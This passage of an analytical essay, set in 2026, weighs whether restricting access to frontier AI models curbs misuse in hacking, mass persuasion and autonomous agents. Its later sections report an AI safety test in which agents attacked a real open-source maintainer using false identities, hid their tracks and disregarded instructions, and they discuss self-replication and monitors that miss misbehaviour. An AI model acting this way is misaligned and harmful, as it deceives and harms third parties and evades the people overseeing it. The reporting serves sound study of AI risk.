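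People also remain part of the process. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported on early users' experience and suggested that results may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their work. The same month, Google disclosed what SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, one that targets a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. The criminals had a model capable enough to develop the exploit but failed to use it on a mass scale as planned, probably because of their own errors. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* offers another possible reason, that the company found the exploit in time.

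### Many more known flaws, somewhat more attacks

If capability translated directly into harm, attacks should have surged along with the number of newly found software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records published flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports a slightly lower count of 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including a backlog of older reports and the growing amount of software.

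The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less. VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*), Cisco's security unit Talos (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) and Google (Greig, 2026, *Google*) have each compared the two. Their totals differ because each keeps its own list and covers a different period.

| Who counted | Period | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
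|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Cisco Talos | Reported in October 2026, against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | Doubled, to 10,740 a month | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. This suggests that attackers exploit few of the flaws that are found. But the number of exploited flaws has grown by roughly two-thirds, from fewer than 11 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026, based on Google's count.

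Garrity concluded that frontier models' hacking abilities were overhyped relative to the evidence. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This shows that AI-found flaws aren't unusually attractive to attackers, but we can't tell from it how many attackers used AI, because the figure is based on who found each flaw, not on who exploited it or how.

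The counts also don't reflect how many victims each flaw has, so a flaw that lets criminals into ten thousand companies counts the same as one that lets them into a single company. The 2026 figures are also incomplete and will rise, because evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

Anthropic's restrictions also make the data harder to interpret, because hardly any attacker could use Mythos Preview during the first half of the year. A modest rise in exploited flaws might mean that better models make little difference, or that keeping Mythos Preview from attackers worked. GPT-5.5 is some evidence against the second explanation, since it was generally available, scored well on many of the same tests and caused no catastrophe, although it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws.

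### Faster attacks on slow patchers

By Garrity's count, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches, which reveal what was wrong with the old version, rather than to look for new flaws. If so, every flaw a defender finds and publishes also helps attackers against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

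An autonomous AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which businesses use to manage remote access. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week. In November, attackers exploited a critical flaw in the website software Drupal that Anthropic's scanner had discovered. The American government gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026).

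Many organisations take far longer than three days to patch known flaws. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that 46% of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting in mid-2026 dated from before that year. According to Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review*, the most heavily targeted flaw of 2025 had been public for only three weeks by the end of the year, but the seventh most targeted had been public for twelve years, so attackers didn't need a frontier model to learn about it.

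Finding more flaws can also overwhelm the people who repair them. By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in open-source software but marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. This criticism leaves out some of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without appearing in that record. Volunteers who maintain free software still have a backlog, and better AI discovery alone will lengthen it.

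### Which step holds the attacker back

An attack usually has several stages, and a model can improve only the ones it affects. Suppose that a biological attack needs a sound plan, successful laboratory work and effective release, with chances of 1 in 5, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10. The overall chance is:

0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0004

A model that makes the plan perfect raises the chance of success fivefold, to 0.002, and a more capable model can't raise it further through planning alone. If the model also makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely, the chance reaches 0.0028, seven times the original. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model's scores can keep rising while the danger from novices levels off, and why that danger would rise sharply if a model began to help with the hardest stage.

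Getting the material is still the hardest stage of making a nuclear weapon, according to *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a Frontier Model Forum report that draws on the industry body's workshops with nuclear experts. In biology, the hardest stage depends on the attacker. Novices seem to be limited by laboratory skill and by getting the right materials, which is why the models of 2025 helped them much more with written tasks than with laboratory work. A trained scientist already has much of the skill and can recognise a bad answer, so a more capable model may help that person more than a beginner. Neither of the 2026 trials tested this, and it can't be inferred from novices' results. The strongest case for controlling frontier models in biology is therefore probably that they could help a small number of skilled people, who are also better placed than most to get around the controls.

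More capable models help hackers most against well-maintained systems, where an attacker has to find or exploit a new flaw. Against neglected systems, an attacker can often use an old flaw and a published exploit, and a better model mainly lets the same person attack more targets in less time. Such attacks can still do serious damage, as the extortion campaigns with Claude models below the Mythos class showed. Keeping the newest model from criminals would do little to protect organizations, such as hospitals, that haven't patched their systems.

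## Does mass persuasion require the largest models?

A model can talk to people directly, so someone who wants to change their minds needs neither a laboratory nor a software flaw. The fear is that a small group with a very capable model could sway an election, radicalise recruits or talk a vulnerable person into violence.

Hinton said in a 2023 television interview that AI systems would become very good at manipulating people, having learned from every novel and from Machiavelli. He was thinking mainly of systems that talk people out of switching them off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted the same year that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it did in general intelligence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite as earlier warnings both Altman's prediction and the *International AI Safety Report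 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. They also write that elections, lobbying and fundraising could come to depend on who can use the most powerful systems. AI could let propagandists and scammers do without most of the many human workers they have always needed.

### What makes a model persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had already begun testing that link with Tappin and other colleagues in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). They had 24 models write short messages on ten American policy issues and tested the messages on nearly 26,000 adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. Persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion parameters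 to 70 billion would therefore help as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, at a small fraction of the cost.

Even this probably overstates how much size matters among the best models. The smallest models often wrote garbled text or went off topic, and once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models at the time, weren't significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

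A single message is a weak test of a chatbot's persuasiveness because a chatbot can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested conversations, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written.

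The researchers estimated separately how much each of several changes added. A prompt is the written instruction that tells a model what to do.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, at about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
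| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The updated GPT-4o, from March 2025, also beat Grok 3, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used roughly twelve times as much training compute. The researchers found no reliable benefit from size among models post-trained by their own developers. They estimated a gain of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. That interval includes the 1.6 points in the table, so size may still matter at the frontier, but post-training can easily outweigh it.

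The experiments also tested whether a small open-weight model could match a large one. Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 points on its own. The researchers then had it write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and a separate reward model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the shift to about 9 points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models.

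That conclusion needs a qualification. Llama wrote the replies, but the reward model that chose between them was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. The researchers also retrained open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Success would have made a small model persuasive on its own, but the retraining produced no significant gain.

An open-weight model could probably do the choosing by now, but whoever built the system would still need data. The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations. If each took nine minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the 2026 study, their time alone would cost about £100,000. A political party or a well-funded movement could afford that, but a lone extremist would have to wait for someone else to publish the result.

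Prompting, by contrast, is nearly free. The models were 27% more persuasive when prompted to use facts and evidence than when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Small models may benefit less from such prompts. The literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting its persuasiveness on request.

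### Speed and the number of claims

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

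The 2026 study compared leading models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinions 4.6 points further. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

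Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money per person than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the model gave about 15 pence more.

If the advantage comes from producing many claims quickly, small models should share much of it. In separate experiments with similar methods, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and Llama, with GPT-4o choosing its replies, shifted them by about 9. However, the 2026 study didn't test a small model against the debaters. The choice of model also still makes some difference, since Claude Opus 4.6 consistently outperformed the other models.

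### Elections and personalised arguments

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

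In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. These effects are larger than those of a typical video advertisement, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven leading models had a similar advantage over campaign adverts, though on only two issues.

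Another common fear is that a model could tailor its argument to each voter. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties, when it had those details, but it had no clear advantage without them.

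Other research found much less benefit from tailoring. It added only 0.4 points in the far larger British experiments of 2025, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign probably gains little by giving a model the sort of personal details these studies used.

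### Paid participants and an unwilling public

To be persuaded, a person must receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to expect someone to stay when they are free to leave. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

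Some invented numbers show how much reach matters. Suppose that a ten-point shift means ten more people in every hundred take the campaign's side:

| Method | People reached | Shift | People won over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot conversation | 10,000 | 10 points | 1,000 |
| Same, with ten times the training compute | 10,000 | 11.6 points | 1,160 |
| Crude video | 1,000,000 | 1 point | 10,000 |

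The larger model wins over 160 more people. The campaign could match that with the original model by getting another 1,600 people to open the chat. The real experiments measured average movement on a scale, not the share of people who switched sides, so the table is only a guide to proportions.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 study again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. With the same proportional decline, about 150 of the chatbot's 1,000 converts would remain. The decline matters less to a campaign that can talk to voters the week before an election than to a movement that needs lasting support.

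People may also discount a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting participants' misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect.

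Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably weren't a substantial threat to democracy in 2025, because campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, but this gives reach to the companies that run the popular services, not to a small group with its own model.

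### How far real campaigns have spread

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The local staff seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

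Some of the forgeries spread widely. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. The operation therefore reached far more people through the outlets than through its own accounts, though it used the same AI service for both.

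OpenAI rates such campaigns on a six-point scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a 1 means a campaign stayed within one community on one platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. None of the first five campaigns OpenAI reported scored above 2, but the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4. These scores measure how far a campaign spread, not how many people changed their minds.

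Both campaigns appear to have had links to states, though OpenAI didn't name a government agency behind either. OpenAI connected the Russian operators to Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the Wagner mercenary group, and thought the Iranian campaign resembled the work of a commercial firm for a client. A non-state group with enough money could presumably hire a similar firm. The money would pay for staff, contacts and plausible false identities, most of which a more capable model wouldn't supply.

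OpenAI itself said that the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though some of the work was easier. *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the research company Graphika, similarly found that AI had mostly made influence campaigns faster and larger, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

### Radicalisation

Average shifts in opinion are a poor measure of the danger from terrorist recruitment, because a recruiter needs to change only a few people's views drastically, while an election campaign has to change many people's views slightly. Suppose a chatbot could turn one in every 100,000 people it talked to towards violence. If it talked to a million people, it would produce ten potential attackers, but an experiment with 77,000 participants would probably include at most one.

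Researchers can't ethically try to turn people into terrorists, so they rely on less direct evidence. The 2026 study cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it persuaded them to give such beliefs up. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important terrorist uses of AI. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, argues that language models could help terrorist fundraisers tailor personal appeals to different cultures. Both claims are forecasts, and none of these uses would obviously require a frontier model.

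One of the best-known cases involved a much weaker model than today's. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. He had apparently formed the plan before he began using the app, and he was mentally ill, so the chatbot may only have encouraged him. But repeatedly agreeing with someone takes little expertise, and many small models can do it.

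### What a better persuader might change

Access to the largest models is probably not what limits a small group that wants to influence the public. A larger model makes a conversation a point or two more persuasive, but most people will never have that conversation, and good prompting adds about as much at no extra cost. Attention, money and trusted intermediaries are harder to get. Access to the best post-training may matter more than access to the largest model, since developers keep their methods secret and the gains can be larger.

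Future models may nevertheless persuade people in ways that these experiments miss. The 2024 study predicted that larger models would soon stop producing more persuasive messages, but it tested only single messages, and experiments a year later found conversation considerably more effective. Those later experiments mostly consisted of short text conversations between strangers, whereas a future model might speak aloud, remember what it learned about someone and keep up a friendship for months. Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestions for further research include testing spoken and repeated conversations.

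This possibility is most worrying when the target is one person, such as a laboratory worker with access to dangerous pathogens. An attacker wouldn't need to reach a large audience, and a small advantage in persuasion could determine whether the attempt succeeds. Even then, a limit on training compute wouldn't cover a small model that post-training had made highly persuasive.

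## What changes when AI can act on its own?

Supporters of restricting access worry that an attacker who can't persuade a skilled person to help could use an AI agent to do that person's work instead. Separately, they worry that someone will give a capable agent a harmful goal, or run it carelessly, and nobody will be able to stop it. Keeping outsiders away from the best agents would make it harder for attackers to replace recruits with AI. It would do much less to prevent runaway agents, because one of the best-documented cases so far happened during a government's own safety testing.

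### Agents in place of recruits

Accomplices are a secret group's main resource but also its main weakness, because they quarrel, lose their nerve and talk. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of exposing the plot in a given year. With twenty members, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five, it is 23%. If AI agents could do the work of the other fifteen, the plot would be much more likely to stay secret for the year.

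AI agents could raise two terms in the earlier formula for expected harm. More people might attempt an attack, because some would-be attackers give up when they lack accomplices, and a small group would be more likely to succeed.

Using agents on a company's service risks exposure, since the company may be able to read their work just as it can read a chat. Agents can replace programmers, translators and researchers, as Claude Code did for the weapons cell in Yemen, but they can't grow cells, drive a truck or fire a gun. So they probably help hackers a great deal and bombers much less.

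### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely used measure of what agents can do without help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people and AI agents attempt the same software, machine-learning and hacking tasks, and METR records how long the people take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

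METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.6 soon reached about twelve. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

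The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate.

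A secret operation usually needs better than even odds. METR fits a curve that can be written as:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the agent's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative b of 0.8, the agent succeeds on 50% of week-long tasks, 80% of seven-hour tasks and 95% of one-hour tasks. A plan that needs five week-long tasks in a row to succeed would work about 3% of the time, compared with 77% for a plan with five one-hour tasks.

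Retrying improves these odds only if the group can tell that a task has failed and the failure doesn't alert anyone. Even then it may not help much, because METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the November update, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kelly Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the institute's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). For now, agents seem better at replacing a group's technicians than its planners. Breaking into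 computers suits them unusually well because an agent can usually tell whether it got in.

### The intrusion of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code as an agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attempts succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

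Security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other companies check the account or look for the same intruders. It also had to correct a claim that the agents made thousands of requests per second; they made thousands in all, often several per second. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get the models to do so much when everyone else found them frustrating. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

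The share of work done by AI is hard to interpret, because an operation can depend heavily on a tenth of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents and approved the important steps. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results. The attackers had apparently used AI to replace a team of ordinary operators, but they still needed experts in charge.

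Criminals and a lone activist ran similar campaigns in 2026, which has made the basic account easier to believe. The complaint about the lack of published traces was still reasonable.

### What a hundred agents cost

Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text, usually part of a word. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the five-hour horizon, its published prices were $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read. Storing text for reuse cost $6.25 per million tokens, and rereading it cost $0.50 per million.

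Rereading matters because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent takes a step every 30 seconds, nonstop, for 30 days, which is 86,400 steps. At each step it writes 600 tokens, reads and stores 1,000 new ones, and rereads 60,000 old ones.

| Use | Tokens in a month | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing | 52 million | $1,300 |
| Reading and storing new text | 86 million | $540 |
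| Rereading earlier text | 5.2 billion | $2,590 |
| One agent | | $4,430 |
| One hundred agents | | $443,000 |

This cost estimate uses real prices but a guessed workload. An agent that reread twice as much would cost nearly 60% more, and one that spent half its time waiting would cost half as much. Newer models also have different prices, so the total is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

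A poor group couldn't afford a hundred agents. Most of the European terrorist plots that Zhang cites cost less than $50,000, and $50,000 would pay for eleven agents for a month. But one agent costs about $1,000 for a week, which almost anyone could afford, and a lone attacker who lacks a programmer may need only one agent.

The bill is modest for a rich group, falling below the $1 million to $10 million that Zhang estimates for a Conti campaign. Aum Shinrikyo's spending on chemical weapons would have paid for a hundred agents for thirteen years. Such a group would be more likely to run out of useful work to divide among the agents, or of people able to check the results, than of money. Stolen API keys make the agents free to use, as they did for the French-speaking activist, but the keys' owner would probably notice a $443,000 bill.

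Money affects how many agents a group can run much more than whether it can run any. Access to capable agents therefore matters more, because a group that has it no longer needs much else to start a hacking campaign.

### The agent that attacked a stranger

In July 2026 the UK's AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

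In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

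The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't forbidden them to use the internet against other people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the task properly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

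One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It had called the people it was attacking "personas". AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the agent carry on.

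With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as an attack, and the model may give less weight to an instruction in a summary than to one in the original prompt. Still, a simple misunderstanding can't explain why a model would give the right answer and then act against it.

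Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, but never equally bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was real. It often cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. It sometimes treated the year being 2026 as evidence that the environment was fake. The researchers suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

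They also ran eight models, again with the filters off, through 100 other simulated scenarios in which an agent might attack an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
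| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record offers limited reassurance, because a model that stops only when it gets stuck may go further once it becomes more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its behavior in the simulations may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

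The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, a more capable model needn't be more reckless. Settling the question would require observing models that don't suspect a test.

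Other developers have had similar trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistaken setting had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but those transcripts came largely from tests and training, so the search provides little evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

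### Could an agent keep itself running?

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert because it controlled the machines. Nobody could stop an agent that way once it had copied itself to machines outside their control. To keep running there, the agent would need to obtain the model's weights, find computers to run them on, pay for those computers and avoid detection. Researchers usually test these steps separately, in simplified and closed environments.

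Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The agents already had the files and a machine that allowed them to be copied, so the trials showed that a model could do the technical work but not that it could get past security.

AISI's RepliBench, released in April 2025, tested more of the skills a model needs to replicate itself, using 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and take model weights from weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that none of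 the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

Later that year METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also a low risk for "rogue replication". OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published assessment. More importantly, the model had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about a fifteenth of a working week, so the assessment is little evidence of the risk from the agents of late 2026.

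An agent can also outlast its operator's control without copying itself. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them, so stopping the first run didn't end its effects. GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help AISI clean up what the agents left behind.

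Whether an agent can be shut down depends largely on who holds the model's weights. An agent running on a closed model normally has no copy of them, so the model's developer can stop it by cutting off the account. If the model is open-weight, the agent can download another copy, and then only the owner of the computers it runs on can stop it. The risk of unstoppable agents therefore depends partly on whether developers release weights or lose control of them, though no test has yet produced an agent that can manage the whole process of copying itself and staying running against real defences.

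### The people who already have access

Agents make restricting access more valuable in one respect. A gang that loses a capable agent has to find and pay skilled people who will keep quiet, which is a much bigger obstacle than losing a chatbot's advice.

Restricting access would also reduce the number of careless operators. A criminal gang seeking a ransom has reasons to avoid a disaster, but an AI agent with loose instructions and a strong tendency to complete its task might shut down a hospital the gang would have left alone. If one long hacking task in a thousand went far beyond what the operator intended, ten thousand such tasks a month would produce ten incidents, and a million would produce a thousand.

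Mythos 5 was already a restricted model when it attacked the maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered it only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into its public model, Fable 5. This arrangement is a sensible way to keep a hacking tool from criminals, but it also means that the customers with the most powerful agents have the fewest automatic safeguards against those agents harming others. AISI warns that harm can come from agents in internal research or other privileged settings, as well as from deliberate misuse of public models.

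Protecting against this means controlling what an agent can reach and watching it as it works. AISI's general security monitoring detected the July activity only when data began leaving through an anonymity network, after agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. It argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). Live monitoring can still miss misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the similar incidents because the model's stated reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

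None of these measures depends on keeping outsiders away from the model. AISI would easily have passed a check on customers' identity and purpose.

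## How quickly do smaller and open models catch up?

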